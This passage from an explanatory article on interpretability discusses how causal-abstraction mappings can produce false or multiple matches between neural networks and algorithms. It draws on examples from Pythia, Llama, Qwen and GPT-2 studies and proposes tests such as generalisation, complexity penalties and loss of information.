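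A linear mapping can describe this state by gender, g, and m = n − 2g, where n is grammatical number, without losing information. For "the man", m is 1. If an experimenter copies g = 1 from a sentence about a woman and keeps m at 1, then n = m + 2g = 3, and the verb becomes plural. Gender now appears to control the verb, but only because the intervention holds m fixed instead of n. *Parasite Features* reports training such a mapping for the language model Pythia-1B. It also proves that linear mappings can produce such false matches under fairly mild conditions, and that rotations can do so under stricter ones.

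A more plausible hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits and carrying 1 to the tens if their sum is greater than 9. Rotations failed to locate a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the researchers found one with a slightly more flexible linear mapping. Copying "no carry" into the model as it added 27 and 64 changed its answer from 91 to 81. Yet when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the mapping used, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. These dimensions can control the answer, but the model seems to depend on them very little. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the match is false.

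The geometry provides another check on whether a match is real. For the real rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could also change the verb. In both false matches, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

### Requiring the mapping to work on new inputs

A mapping that only records the right answers should fail on inputs it wasn't trained on, but whether a test reveals this depends on how new the inputs are. The nonlinear mappings for the Pythia models worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested them on different names. The mappings had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read their order. The false match for the carry variable also worked on held-out sums, so success on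 new examples of the same kind doesn't show that a match is real.

Geiger, Harding and Icard favour generalisation as a test because a general algorithm makes predictions beyond the original task. If a child who can compare shapes and faces really uses the obvious algorithm, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear mappings and used them to predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price falls between two limits in one currency may fail in another.

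A mapping can also fail on new inputs because the network uses different mechanisms for them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first entity in a prompt had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth entity. Researchers who required one explanation to cover both kinds of question would have rejected a good account of the first kind.

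### Counting the mapping's own complexity

Researchers could also give a match less weight when the mapping is more complex, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set this penalty. The same problem arose with probes, and researchers never agreed on how to trade accuracy against complexity. A practical alternative is to apply the same kind of mapping to a network with random parameters. If the random network matches the algorithm equally well, the match is no evidence of what the trained network has learned.

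*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards:

- each variable of the algorithm must correspond to a separate group of the network's variables;
- mappings lose marks if they ignore real causal influences;
- tests must change several variables at once.

It concludes that they reduce the problem of contrived mappings without eliminating it.

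A penalty could also lead researchers to reject a correct match. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a simple version, a sender adds a secret random number to each message and keeps only the last two digits. With the keys 57 and 88, the numbers 1 and 2 become 58 and 90. The computer adds these and keeps the last two digits, 48. The keys add up to 45 in the same way, so the receiver subtracts 45 and gets 3. The computer has added 1 and 2, although its states look random to anyone without the keys. For a large computation, the correct mapping to the algorithm would have to include many keys, so a strict penalty would rule it out. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network that computes this way.

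### Several explanations for one network

Even a simple mapping can match one network to two different algorithms. Suppose three hidden units copy the inputs a, b and c, and the output unit adds them. A rotation of the hidden space can make a + b, up to scale, one of the new coordinates. Copying that coordinate's value from input (4, 4, 1) into the run on input (1, 2, 3) changes the hidden state to (3.5, 4.5, 3). The output is then 11, the same result as replacing a + b with 8 in the algorithm (a + b) + c. Another rotation makes b + c a coordinate, up to scale. Copying its value from input (4, 4, 2) into the same run changes the hidden state to (1, 2.5, 3.5). The output is then 7, the same result as replacing b + c with 6 in the algorithm a + (b + c). Both algorithms match the network in this way for every pair of inputs, and the two rotations are equally complex.

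In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for different ways to interpret a small network as an algorithm. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. They tested two algorithms against groups of its neurons and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. They also started from the network and found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logical operations.

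When the experiment was repeated with layers of two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four operations. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

Similar evidence comes from language models, where checking every candidate is impossible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz studied two-step questions, such as finding the country of the Eiffel Tower and then its capital. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question about the country could change the answer from "Paris" to "France". Across three models, the 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases.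 In 17 of these, either of two non-overlapping subsets of the neurons was enough to change it.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Location matters for deciding which neurons to remove, but it matters less for describing the steps the network follows, since two interchangeable circuits may carry out the same steps. They also consider the view that an explanation only has to help people predict and control a system, in which case having several is not a problem. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results.

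A layer can rule out an algorithm more decisively if it has lost information that the algorithm needs. The network with the units a + b + c and a + b − c has the same hidden state for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), although b + c is 5 for one and 4 for the other. No mapping, however complex, can recover b + c from this layer, so a + (b + c) can't describe what the network computes from there on. Such evidence is rare in language models, because their hidden states almost always determine the whole input. At layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, Pîslar and colleagues could use a rotation to locate only the total, but if the hidden states there still determine a, b and c, a more complex mapping could also locate a + b or b + c.
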